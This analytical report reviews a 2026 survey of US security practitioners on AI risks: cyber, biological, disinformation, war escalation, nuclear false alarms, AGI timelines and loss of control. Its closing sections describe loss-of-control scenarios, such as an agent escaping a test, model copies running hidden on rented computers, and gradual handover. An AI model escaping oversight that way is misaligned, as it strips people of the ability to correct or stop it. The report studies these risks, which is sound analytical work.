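*AI is Now the Central Challenge of Federal Cybersecurity* (Booz Allen, 2026) polled just over 100 US federal cyber and IT leaders, and 79 percent were extremely or very concerned about adversaries using AI to speed up attacks on their agency. The AI threat that worried them most was faster exploitation of vulnerabilities, which the IST respondents also put first. Booz Allen sells cyber defence to the government, so it benefits from alarming results. That is a reason to discount the 79 percent, but less of a reason to doubt the order of the threats, since the company could sell protection against any of them.

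When the federal leaders rated each threat separately, four of the five threats had similar results, with between 81 and 85 percent at least somewhat concerned about each. One threat ranked clearly first only when they had to choose one.

The chief information security officers of the US states, who protect their governments' computer systems, worry less about AI as a separate threat. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* covers all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Fifty-five percent of these officers counted AI-enabled attacks as a threat for the coming year, down from 71 percent in 2024. Breaches through contractors and other outside parties came first at 78 percent, followed by phishing (fake messages used to steal passwords) at 67 percent.

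The officers may not feel safer despite the fall from 71 to 55 percent. Over roughly the same period, the share who were extremely or very confident that their state's data was protected fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2026. AI is often a tool for other kinds of attack, so an officer who expects a flood of AI-written fake messages could reasonably report it under phishing. Either way, the state officers agree with the IST respondents that the weak points are ordinary ones.

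### Biological and chemical weapons

Most of the 25 people who answered the section on biological and chemical weapons thought that AI makes biological weapons easier to develop, or soon will. Thirty-three percent said AI already raises the risk meaningfully, and 37 percent said it will within two to three years (about nine people each). Twelve percent thought it was unlikely ever to do so.

IST adds the two larger groups together to get 70 percent. This total fairly summarises where respondents think the risk is heading, but it combines people who disagree about whether the risk has already risen. Those who think it has would want controls on the models now in use. Someone who expects the rise in 2029 might prefer to use the time to build defences, and could still change their mind if the next models prove less useful in a laboratory than they feared.

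At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who contributed to the survey, was surprised by how much the respondents agreed. According to Mauro, Hopkins had found less agreement in conversations with people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. This is an impression, not a survey result, but it is worth taking seriously because people who have done the experiments know how often they fail, while security specialists are used to thinking about who might want such a weapon and how many attempts they could make.

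Respondents broadly accepted that AI can already design pathogens, including variants that do not exist in nature, but they disagreed about how much this matters. A group that wants to cause an epidemic has to choose or design an agent, obtain the genetic material, grow the organism, keep it alive in storage and spread it effectively. Some respondents thought the physical work is the main obstacle, because a better design makes little difference if the group can't grow or spread the pathogen. One called custom design "neat and exciting and scary" but far less important than the laboratory work.

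Others thought the design capability alarming in itself, and one warned against assuming that today's limits will last. AI could also help with the physical work, for example by explaining why a culture had died or how to store it properly, which weakens the argument about bottlenecks. Settling the dispute would require measuring how much AI helps inexperienced people in a real laboratory, and a survey of officials can't do that.

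Respondents also disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes are more likely to carry out an attack. The answer depends partly on how much laboratory skill AI can replace. If that skill is the main obstacle, AI design tools mostly help governments that already have laboratories and trained staff. If AI can replace much of it, small groups gain far more, and the number of possible attackers rises.

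These respondents were more worried about biological weapons than chemical ones. Sixty-four percent were very or extremely concerned that AI would make it harder to separate peaceful biological research from weapons work, compared with 41 percent for chemistry. One respondent explained that biology "replicates and expands". An attacker using chemicals needs more of them to harm more people, while a contagious virus spreads without further effort.

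Fifty-two percent of respondents thought AI favoured attackers, 24 percent expected attack and defence to advance roughly together, and 12 percent thought AI favoured defenders. Asked which use of AI would do most to reduce the threat, 36 percent chose spotting outbreaks early, 20 percent chose screening orders for synthetic DNA, and another 20 percent chose developing treatments and vaccines faster. Of these, only screening could stop an attack before it begins, by catching a dangerous design before anyone has the material to grow it. Early detection limits the damage even if every earlier safeguard has failed.

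### Disinformation

Practitioners see disinformation partly as an attack on the government's own judgment. When they ranked AI disinformation threats, 60 percent put influence campaigns that AI runs and adapts by itself, faster than anyone can counter them, in their top three. Fifty-five percent did the same for fake intelligence products, such as a forged report that sways a policy decision during a crisis. A loss of confidence in genuine intercepts and satellite images received a similar average score.

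The influence campaigns could target voters, soldiers or anyone else. The other two scenarios are about analysts and the officials they advise. Better forgery makes officials more likely both to believe fake evidence and to dismiss real evidence. For example, they may act on a threat that does not exist because they believe a fake image of missiles leaving their shelters, or ignore a real image of this after seeing ten convincing fakes that month.

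Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give an example from July 2026, after the survey had closed. Google briefly offered a tool on Google Earth that let anyone generate fake satellite images. Within a day, people had circulated fake images of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites and would not rely on such images, but journalists, traders and smaller governments might.

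They also worry about propaganda getting into the data used to train AI models. They cite the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found that the number of English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in a large public web archive grew from 37 to about 40,000 in a year. Many developers train their models on this archive, so the increase is good evidence that the propaganda is reaching places where developers collect data. It is much weaker evidence that models now repeat the propaganda to users, because the archive contains billions of other pages.

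Overall, 51 percent of respondents rated AI information warfare a high or critical threat to decisions by national leaders, including 17 percent who rated it critical. Eight percent rated it low.

Eighty-seven percent of respondents thought AI could work out sensitive information from public sources, for example by combining ship schedules, staff photographs and procurement notices to locate a secret project, but only 6 percent ranked this among their top three threats, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST suggests that a shortage of technical expertise may explain the gap. Respondents could also have taken the danger seriously and left it out because they had only three choices. The United States also benefits from this ability, because its analysts can use AI to learn about other countries.

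### Does the question explain why misuse came first?

IST asked about threats to US national security, and that wording brings foreign enemies to mind. Respondents might have answered differently if asked about threats from AI to the world. Their ranking could therefore reflect their judgment about AI, the habits of their profession or the wording of the question.

The phrase "adversarial misuse" is also ambiguous. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect the 72 percent to a fear that adversaries will erode the technological lead of the United States, which is different from the fear that a terrorist group will make a virus. Some respondents may have been thinking of biological and cyber weapons, and others of China.

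Broad options also attract more votes than narrow ones. If IST had listed biological weapons and cyberattacks separately, each would probably have scored below 72 percent. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) did list AI separately from related risks, and respondents ranked the harmful effects of AI 30th among global risks over two years and cyber insecurity sixth. The Forum suggests that respondents may have counted some dangers from AI under other headings, such as armed conflict or disinformation.

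The same practitioners, however, did not always put a foreign enemy first when one was on the list. On AI in the military, they were most worried about decisions moving too fast for human commanders, and they ranked adversaries' AI eroding the US lead third. On nuclear weapons, they feared an accident more than a deliberate attack. These questions were about the military's own use of AI, which naturally directs attention to its own mistakes.

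IST's purpose does not explain the result either. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) lists a catastrophic loss of control among the subjects the organisation wanted to study. If the project's aims had influenced who took part or how they answered, that influence would probably have favoured loss of control over misuse.

A survey of other experts allows a rough comparison. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes a study in which 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats to Australia. Their top priority was AI giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or building biological weapons. They thought this was 40 to 50 percent likely to cause at least moderate harm within five years, compared with 10 to 20 percent for AI companies losing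 control of a model. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths or $20 million in costs. One bad cyberattack could pass that threshold, which makes the high probability for misuse less surprising.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full paper on the MIT study, covers a question that isn't about any single country. The experts rated weapons and cyberattacks, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics (a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems) as equally severe, at 3.49 out of 5. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics. The categories overlap, because a biological weapon made with AI's help could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

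| Who answered | What the question was about | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Threats to the United States | Misuse |
| AI and governance experts (The Strategist) | Threats to Australia | Wider access to dangerous capabilities |
| AI experts (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | Harm in general | A tie between weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics |
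| Security practitioners | Threats to the world | No known survey |

The survey missing from the last row would separate the effect of the question from the effect of the profession. Without it, the best guess is that misuse would stay near the top however the question was worded, since it was near the top among experts with quite different backgrounds. Its large lead in the IST survey is less certain to hold. Misuse had no lead when AI experts rated harms without a national frame, although part of that difference comes from using ratings instead of a ranking.

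### Where respondents see gaps in the defences

Fifty-nine percent of IST respondents named speed of response among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 48 percent named legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent named coordination between government and companies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the main gaps are institutional rather than technical.

Laws and coordination are clearly institutional. Speed could be institutional or technical, because an agency may respond slowly when it needs several signatures or when it lacks software that detects an attack. The written answers support the institutional reading. Respondents described a government that assumes it has more time than it does, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Some thought officials overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to fit into military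 equipment.

Many also pointed to a shortage of technical staff, which leaves officials dependent on AI companies for information about the companies' own products. Members of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly worried that companies could gain control over their regulators. The IST respondents describe how this could happen without bad intent, since a department that can't test a model has to either trust the seller's claims or go without the model.

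This shortage also weakens model testing and evaluation, the safeguard that respondents rated highest. Seventy-four percent gave it four or five out of five for effectiveness against catastrophic risks from AI. But a group of them said that the government has no independent way to do this testing. A new law requiring tests would not help much if only the companies' own employees could run them.

In the cyber section, 93 percent of respondents wanted some kind of standard for AI-related risks, but they disagreed about which kind. Thirty-six percent preferred federal minimum rules with additions for each industry, 31 percent separate standards for each industry, and 26 percent mandatory federal requirements for all industries. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the 93 percent as favouring "mandatory regulations", but only the option chosen by 26 percent used the word "mandatory".

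Officials who run computer systems describe the obstacles differently. When NASCIO and Deloitte asked state security officers for their five main barriers to dealing with cyber threats, 65 percent named old equipment and software, 65 percent more sophisticated threats and 59 percent a lack of money. In Booz Allen's poll, federal leaders said the biggest barriers to using AI for cyber defence were difficulty connecting it to existing systems and doubts about its reliability. Only 17 percent chose uncertainty about policy or regulation.

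The questions were different, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the contrast makes sense, since people notice the problems they meet in their own work, whether those are missing laws or old servers. For the small water and power companies that IST respondents worry about most, money and equipment may matter more than laws. At the launch event, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, proposed giving such operators privileged access to the best AI defence tools. The operators would still need staff with time to use them.

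## Do these experts expect AI to make war between states more likely?

Most security and foreign policy experts surveyed on this question think AI makes conflict between great powers more likely, but no survey shows by how much. In the IST survey, 54 percent of practitioners expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. Their main worry about military AI in general is that decisions will move too fast for commanders, while their main worry about nuclear weapons is an unintended war.

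### How widely do experts expect it?

The other IST respondents did not choose a direction. Twenty-seven percent were uncertain, and 12 percent chose "other", mostly to say that the effect would depend on factors such as how countries use AI and which of them is ahead. Among those who did choose, nearly nine in ten expected the risk to rise. But the four shares add up to 100 percent, so nobody answered that AI would make no difference. If Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not offer that answer, some of the 54 percent who chose an increase may have expected little change.

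Experts also disagree about whether the risk depends on which state is ahead in AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to affect how much risk of escalation leaders see, but that AI will probably change how they choose their responses.

Practitioners were less sure how AI will affect war in general. When IST asked how AI will reshape conflict, 32 percent were unsure, 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 percent expected no significant change. These answers are compatible with the 54 percent, because a respondent may think AI would make a clash over Taiwan harder to contain without expecting one to happen.

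CFR asked whether the current course of AI development makes relations between the United States and China more or less stable over the next decade, and whether putting AI into military systems makes great power conflict more or less likely by 2035. Brandt and Segal report that respondents thought military AI makes such conflict more likely, but they do not say how many thought so or discuss the answers about stability. They also report that 53 percent thought a US-China conflict would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, which concerns the effects of a war rather than its likelihood.

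Scholars and policymakers who met at the University of Pennsylvania in October 2025 were less worried about the largest wars. Henry and Shattuck report in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* that participants agreed nuclear deterrence still dominates security between great powers, and that AI is unlikely to destroy a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. But they expected AI to speed up decisions and make each side's signals harder to read. The paper summarizes a discussion and gives no vote count, so it does not contradict the IST result. Someone can expect more dangerous crises and still expect leaders to pull back from nuclear war.

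### Five routes to war

CFR asked respondents to rank four sources of escalation risk:

- autonomous weapons acting without adequate human control
- AI-accelerated intelligence and cyberattacks
- misread AI signals during a crisis
- competitive pressure that leads to reckless deployment

Brandt and Segal do not discuss how respondents ranked these routes. IST's list of concerns about military AI included a fifth route, decisions that move too fast for human commanders, which 62 percent of practitioners put among their top three concerns.

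Speed is dangerous because it takes away the time leaders need to find out what has happened and consider alternatives. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers took nearly a week to settle on a blockade of Cuba, and several of them had at first favoured air strikes. If both sides use AI, an air-defence commander who waits an hour for confirmation may lose his radars to an opponent who doesn't wait. Each side then has a reason to let its software act first, even if both would prefer to wait for confirmation.

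A state can also misread a rival's deliberate signals. Henry and Shattuck note that an adversary might take automation as a sign of overwhelming resolve, or of weak resolve because fewer troops are at risk. For example, a government might send fifty uncrewed boats to a disputed reef as a warning. If its rival concludes that a country unwilling to risk sailors won't fight for the reef, and sinks the boats, the government has to decide whether to go to war over them.

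Autonomous weapons could start a fight by hitting the wrong target. Systems that kill without human authorization had the second-highest average score among IST's military concerns. However, an option that explicitly described software failure causing unintended escalation scored below the top three. Some of the worry about speed and autonomous weapons may therefore be about losing battles or killing civilians rather than starting wars.

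Cyber spying could lead to war if the victim mistakes it for the start of an attack. A state that finds an intruder in its missile-warning network can't easily tell whether the intruder is copying files or preparing to shut the network down, so it may decide to act while the network still works.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on Jervis's 1978 theory about this kind of fear. He argued that states seeking only their own safety threaten each other most when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI tools that find software flaws may meet both conditions, since most of IST's cyber respondents expected AI to favour attackers, and both sides can use the same tools.

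Many military officers doubt that a serious conflict would stay in cyberspace. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. The officers disagreed about whether a war fought only in cyberspace is possible in the near future. The most common view in their comments was that cyberattacks alone can't force an enemy to give in. Some added that a cyber conflict would either spread to physical fighting or not amount to a war.

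Competitive pressure affects governments before a crisis begins. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Most of the Finnish officers who answered in autumn 2025 wanted their forces to use AI as widely as possible, and argued that limits would only give the adversary an advantage. If both sides reason this way, both may deploy systems before they finish testing them.

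Military bureaucracy works against such haste. In about a quarter of the IST answers on what holds back military AI, respondents blamed slow, outdated procurement. Slow procurement may delay a dangerous system, but the delay makes the system safer only if somebody uses the time to test it.

### How a mistaken warning could start a nuclear war

Forty-two people answered the nuclear weapons section of IST's survey, mostly specialists in defence or in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Ranking the risks AI brings to nuclear weapons systems, they most often put two in their top three: erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations, and automation bias under time pressure (62 percent each). AI whose reasoning people can't inspect was in the top three for 52 percent. A longer invented case, which builds on the false missile warning in the first section, shows how these risks could combine.

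Two neighbouring nuclear states are in a crisis. Both are moving missiles out of their bases, jamming each other's radios and flying extra patrols. The smaller state uses an AI system that combines radar, satellite and radio data to warn of an attack. Its engineers had to train it mostly on peacetime data because there have been very few nuclear crises.

1. **The system makes a mistake.** The neighbour fires a volley of short-range rockets in an exercise, and the system reports a probable missile attack. An enemy or a third party could cause the same error by feeding it false data.

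2. **The officers on duty can't check the warning in time.** They have about five minutes and want to know which sensor detected what. IST respondents drew a sharp distinction here. Several thought they might come to trust a system that follows fixed rules and lets people trace its reasoning, but not a generative model. One wrote that operators have "no reliable way to independently confirm" what such a model tells them.

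3. **The doubts disappear on the way up.** The officers report an attack "with high confidence", and the president never hears that one radar saw nothing. A second AI tool predicts that the neighbour will back down if the president puts the country's missiles on alert. Respondents also feared that leaders would trust such predictions too much.

4. **The neighbour reacts to a real threat.** Its own system detects the missiles going on alert and reports this correctly. Its generals advise striking before the missiles can leave the ground.

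5. **A president orders a launch.** Both presidents now have good reason to fear an attack, although the first warning was false.

The right response to a warning depends on how likely it is to be real. The table uses made-up figures for a system that detects 99 percent of real attacks.

| Situation | Chance of a real attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
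|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Crisis, system as reliable as in peacetime | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 3 |
| Crisis, unusual activity confuses the system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 11 |

In the second row, a thousand such days would include about one real attack and two false alarms, so one alarm in three would be real. In the third row, they would include one real attack and ten false alarms. Officers who know the system only from peacetime tests would assume the second row applied when the third did, and would think an alarm nearly four times as likely to be real as it was.

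Better AI could also make the crisis safer. If it reduced false alarms to one day in 10,000, about nine in ten alarms would be real. But people check a reliable system less. Earlier research found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Officers might therefore be most likely to believe a false alarm when it is the first after years of good performance.

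A second, independent radar or a telephone call between the presidents could break the chain. So could missiles on submarines, because a president who knows they will survive an attack can wait to see whether the warning is true. This supports the Pennsylvania participants' confidence in deterrence between great powers, but smaller states may have no such submarines. Some IST respondents feared that a weaker state would build an AI version of the Soviet Union's "dead hand", a fast, automated system for launching nuclear weapons, and that this version could malfunction. CSIS warns that an attack that blinds such a state's sensors could trigger its dead hand.

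Half of the 42 respondents were concerned about the use of current and near-term AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including 29 percent who thought the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Twenty-one percent were positive, and 29 percent were neutral or had mixed views. Respondents trusted current AI only with protective functions and hardly at all with command. Almost none thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems. Seventy-two percent were at least moderately concerned that competition over AI in these systems would intensify an arms race.

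Across the whole IST sample, however, 73 percent chose intelligence analysis and early warning as an area where AI could most benefit national security. This need not contradict the nuclear specialists' fears, because an analyst warned that troops are gathering has days to check with other sources, while an officer warned of missiles in flight has minutes. For nuclear weapons, respondents saw the clearest benefit in using AI to monitor whether states keep to arms control agreements.

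### Do military officers trust AI too much?

Experiments with officers and cadets have tested how far they trust AI, but not whether they expect it to cause wars. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. The cadets took part in May 2025 and the others in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

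The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the other group. They changed them 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging how much trust the advice deserved.

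But the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the other group, about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so skill may explain part of the difference. The experiment also lacked the pressure of a real warning, when a wrong answer could kill millions.

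Trusting machines too little can be just as deadly as trusting them too much. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Training officers to doubt every machine would therefore prevent some disasters and make others more likely.

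*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an older experiment with more senior officers. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers. Each read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war against an equal opponent. Details such as the technology's accuracy and the number of civilian deaths varied at random. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 when humans kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when the risk to civilians was highest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09.

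The officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology. This doesn't show that they would resist an arms race, because someone can distrust a weapon and still want it when the enemy has one. The Finnish officers' 2025 arguments against limits are more relevant to whether officers would resist one.

Nearly 500 university students training to become US officers took part in a follow-up in November 2023. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept mistakes if the system contributed a lot to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point result, since cadets could trust AI more than senior officers do and still be more careful than civilians their own age.

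### Red lines and arms control

IST asked practitioners which limits on AI they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control NC3 autonomously | 89% |
| AI must not start military actions that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
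| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomous action without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The two most popular red lines would not have prevented the war in the hypothetical case, because AI gave advice and a president made the decision. Preventing it would take limits on warning systems, or rules about what officers must check before they act on a warning. The Pennsylvania report recommends keeping AI out of nuclear systems altogether, which would remove this danger but also give up any improvement AI might bring in detecting attacks.

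The US and Chinese governments already accept the most popular limit in principle. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). In July 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a similar ban on letting AI decide on a launch, but left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The 96 percent figure therefore shows broad support for a rule that these governments can easily accept, while the harder choices concern the steps before a launch.

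Support is lower for limits on things that governments want to do now. The two least popular red lines concern lethal force and mass surveillance. Contract talks between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over similar issues, autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance.

Sixty-one percent of practitioners wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10 percent were opposed and 17 percent were uncertain. Most of the 14 people who chose "other" gave conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement, and others wanted non-binding norms first. Enforcement is a serious problem because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check their software.

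Respondents to the nuclear section preferred more modest steps. Seventy-two percent supported confidence-building measures for AI, which could include telling other nuclear powers what warning functions use AI. Sixty-two percent supported bans on specific uses, and 59 percent supported using AI to verify treaties. Only 26 percent favoured relying on informal norms alone.

Practitioners' greatest diplomatic concern was the lack of international norms for military AI, which worried 66 percent of them. But when they rated ways to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, international coordination came last, with 44 percent expressing confidence in it.

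### Is war the worst danger from AI?

An expert can expect AI to make war more likely and still worry more about misuse. War between states was not among the top four threats in IST's general ranking, but some respondents may have counted wartime cyberattacks as misuse. CFR's ranking compares sources of escalation only with one another. The Atlantic Council asked about another world war but not about its causes.

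Experts who answer "more likely" may also disagree widely about how much AI raises the risk. For example, two experts might both think a war between the United States and China would kill ten million people, but one believes AI raises the chance of that war by one percentage point (100,000 expected deaths) and the other by a hundredth of a point (1,000 expected deaths). Both would answer "more likely" to CFR and IST. The official in the first section's invented example expected 10,000 deaths from misuse, so the first expert's estimate would put war well above misuse and the second's well below it.

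Pollsters could tell these two experts apart by asking for the chance of war both with and without AI. None of these surveys included both questions.

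## How likely do practitioners think it is that humans lose control of AI?

The median practitioner in IST's survey saw a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Most thought an AI catastrophe that kills millions was much less likely, and a majority put the chance of human extinction below 1 percent. The 33 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what respondents had in mind, because "outside human control" can describe anything from an office that no longer checks its software to a takeover by machines.

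### When do they expect human-level AI?

IST asked about two kinds of future system. "AGI-like" systems would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems (for artificial superintelligence) would significantly surpass humans in all of them. For each kind, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such a system would exist. The 50 percent year counts as their best guess.

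The median best guess for AGI was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected it by 2035. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that the median respondent was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040. The median for the step from AGI to ASI was 2038.

Twenty respondents, or 18 percent of the sample, said that step would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 81 percent expected it within ten years of AGI. This figure probably excludes the twenty, because otherwise almost everyone else must have expected the step within ten years. Without them, 81 percent is about 74 people, or two thirds of the full sample. If the 2038 median also excludes them, counting them as "never" would make it later.

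Nineteen respondents put their three years in an impossible order, for example by giving 2035 for a 10 percent chance and 2032 for a 50 percent chance. Two had exactly reversed the order, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues swapped the years back. For the other 17, they kept only the best guess. About one respondent in six made this kind of mistake, which is a reason to treat the group's other probabilities as rough.

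A panel of AI experts gave much later dates that same spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, thought it equally likely to come before or after 2050. That implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, whereas the median practitioner was 90 percent confident of it by 2040.

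Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Under the panel's definition, AGI must be on the market and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks. IST set neither a price limit nor a performance test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that even AI specialists have no track record of predicting AGI.

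The practitioners expect AGI much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the practitioners' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but their comparison uses two other sources. One is a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects fast progress. The other is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI, which sounds easier to reach than human level in all domains.

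Some forecasts published since the survey closed give even earlier dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the AI Futures Project's dates only slightly earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved them much earlier. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

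| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | April–July 2026 | Human level in all domains | Median 2032 |
| Practitioners | April–July 2026 | Well above human level in all domains | Median 2038 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
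| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI helps with the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this is evidence about automating AI research, not about reaching superintelligence. An AI that is excellent at AI research might still need data from other fields, which could take years to collect. The objection is stronger for the subjects these practitioners know best, because real treaty negotiations, for example, can't be run quickly and in large numbers to train a model. Even so, METR's estimate makes it likely that the practitioners would give earlier dates today. Several told IST that their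 forecasts had already shortened in the months before they answered.

### The case against asking about AGI

A few respondents rejected the question. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." Others said that AI companies define AGI to suit themselves and attract investment, or that security agencies can improve their capabilities without taking a view on whether AGI is coming.

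They are right that a system can be very dangerous while still far from matching humans in every domain. A model that could break into a power company's control system but could not run a hotel would not be AGI under IST's definition, so a government that had tied its emergency plans to the arrival of AGI would not yet have acted. The 18-year gap between the practitioners' median and the expert panel's also shows how little a date for AGI means without a precise definition.

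The idea is more useful for thinking about loss of control than about misuse. People keep control of today's systems partly because they can still do the work themselves and notice mistakes. A system with human-level ability in all domains could also check the work, so organisations would have less reason to employ people who can. Critics of the term still need a way to describe that change.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are fairly close to these critics, since they ask which "specific, well-defined capability thresholds" society should watch for. The critics may still worry about AI. One respondent thought people were vastly overestimating the returns from current systems and vastly underestimating the risks.

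### What could "outside human control" mean?

The median respondent put the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. This figure is a probability estimate, although the Institute for Security and Technology presents it as a share of respondents in its press release. The middle half of respondents gave estimates between 15 and 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents gave an estimate of 10 percent or higher. Answers clustered at the two extremes, so few respondents may have held a view close to the median.

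The press release describes the event as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not use those words where they report the result. The phrase changes the meaning considerably because it excludes temporary losses of control, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment and running for a day before engineers shut it down.

Two months before the survey opened, IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) used the more demanding sense. It defined loss of control as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. It also describes a US Senate bill from September 2025 that defines the term much more broadly, to include a system that deviates from established rules or operates beyond its intended scope. Respondents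 who follow AI policy could have had either definition in mind, or one of their own.

| Possible reading | Example |
|---|---|
| Temporary escape | An AI agent breaks out of a test, and engineers stop it the next day |
| Permanent escape | Copies of a model keep running on rented computers that nobody can find |
| Gradual handover | A ministry leaves so many decisions to AI that its staff can no longer check or replace it |
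| General loss of control | People cannot direct or stop the most capable AI systems anywhere |

An expert could reasonably put the chance of a temporary escape somewhere in the world at 90 percent and the chance of a general loss of control at 2 percent. If some respondents thought the question meant the first and others thought it meant the second, their answers would cluster at the extremes even if they agreed on how likely every event in the table was.

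Practitioners probably also disagree about the risk itself. In their comments, some called a true loss of control relatively improbable, or argued that people can manage systems that have no will of their own. Others considered loss of control one of the most serious and underrated risks.

Many respondents were probably thinking of a gradual loss of control rather than a superintelligent machine that seizes power. The question covered the ten years to 2036, and the median forecast for superintelligence was 2038. Gradual handover also tied for third place in the general ranking of threats. In the comments, several respondents described loss of control as a slow erosion of oversight, and one worried about not knowing which tasks AI had taken over and "what human skills atrophied." Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly also thought loss of control would most likely emerge gradually.

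### Why is extinction so much less likely than loss of control?

Twenty-six percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths before 2050, and 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance. Most of the others put it below 5 percent. A majority of all respondents put the chance of AI-driven extinction within the next 50 years below 1 percent, even though that question covers about twice as many years.

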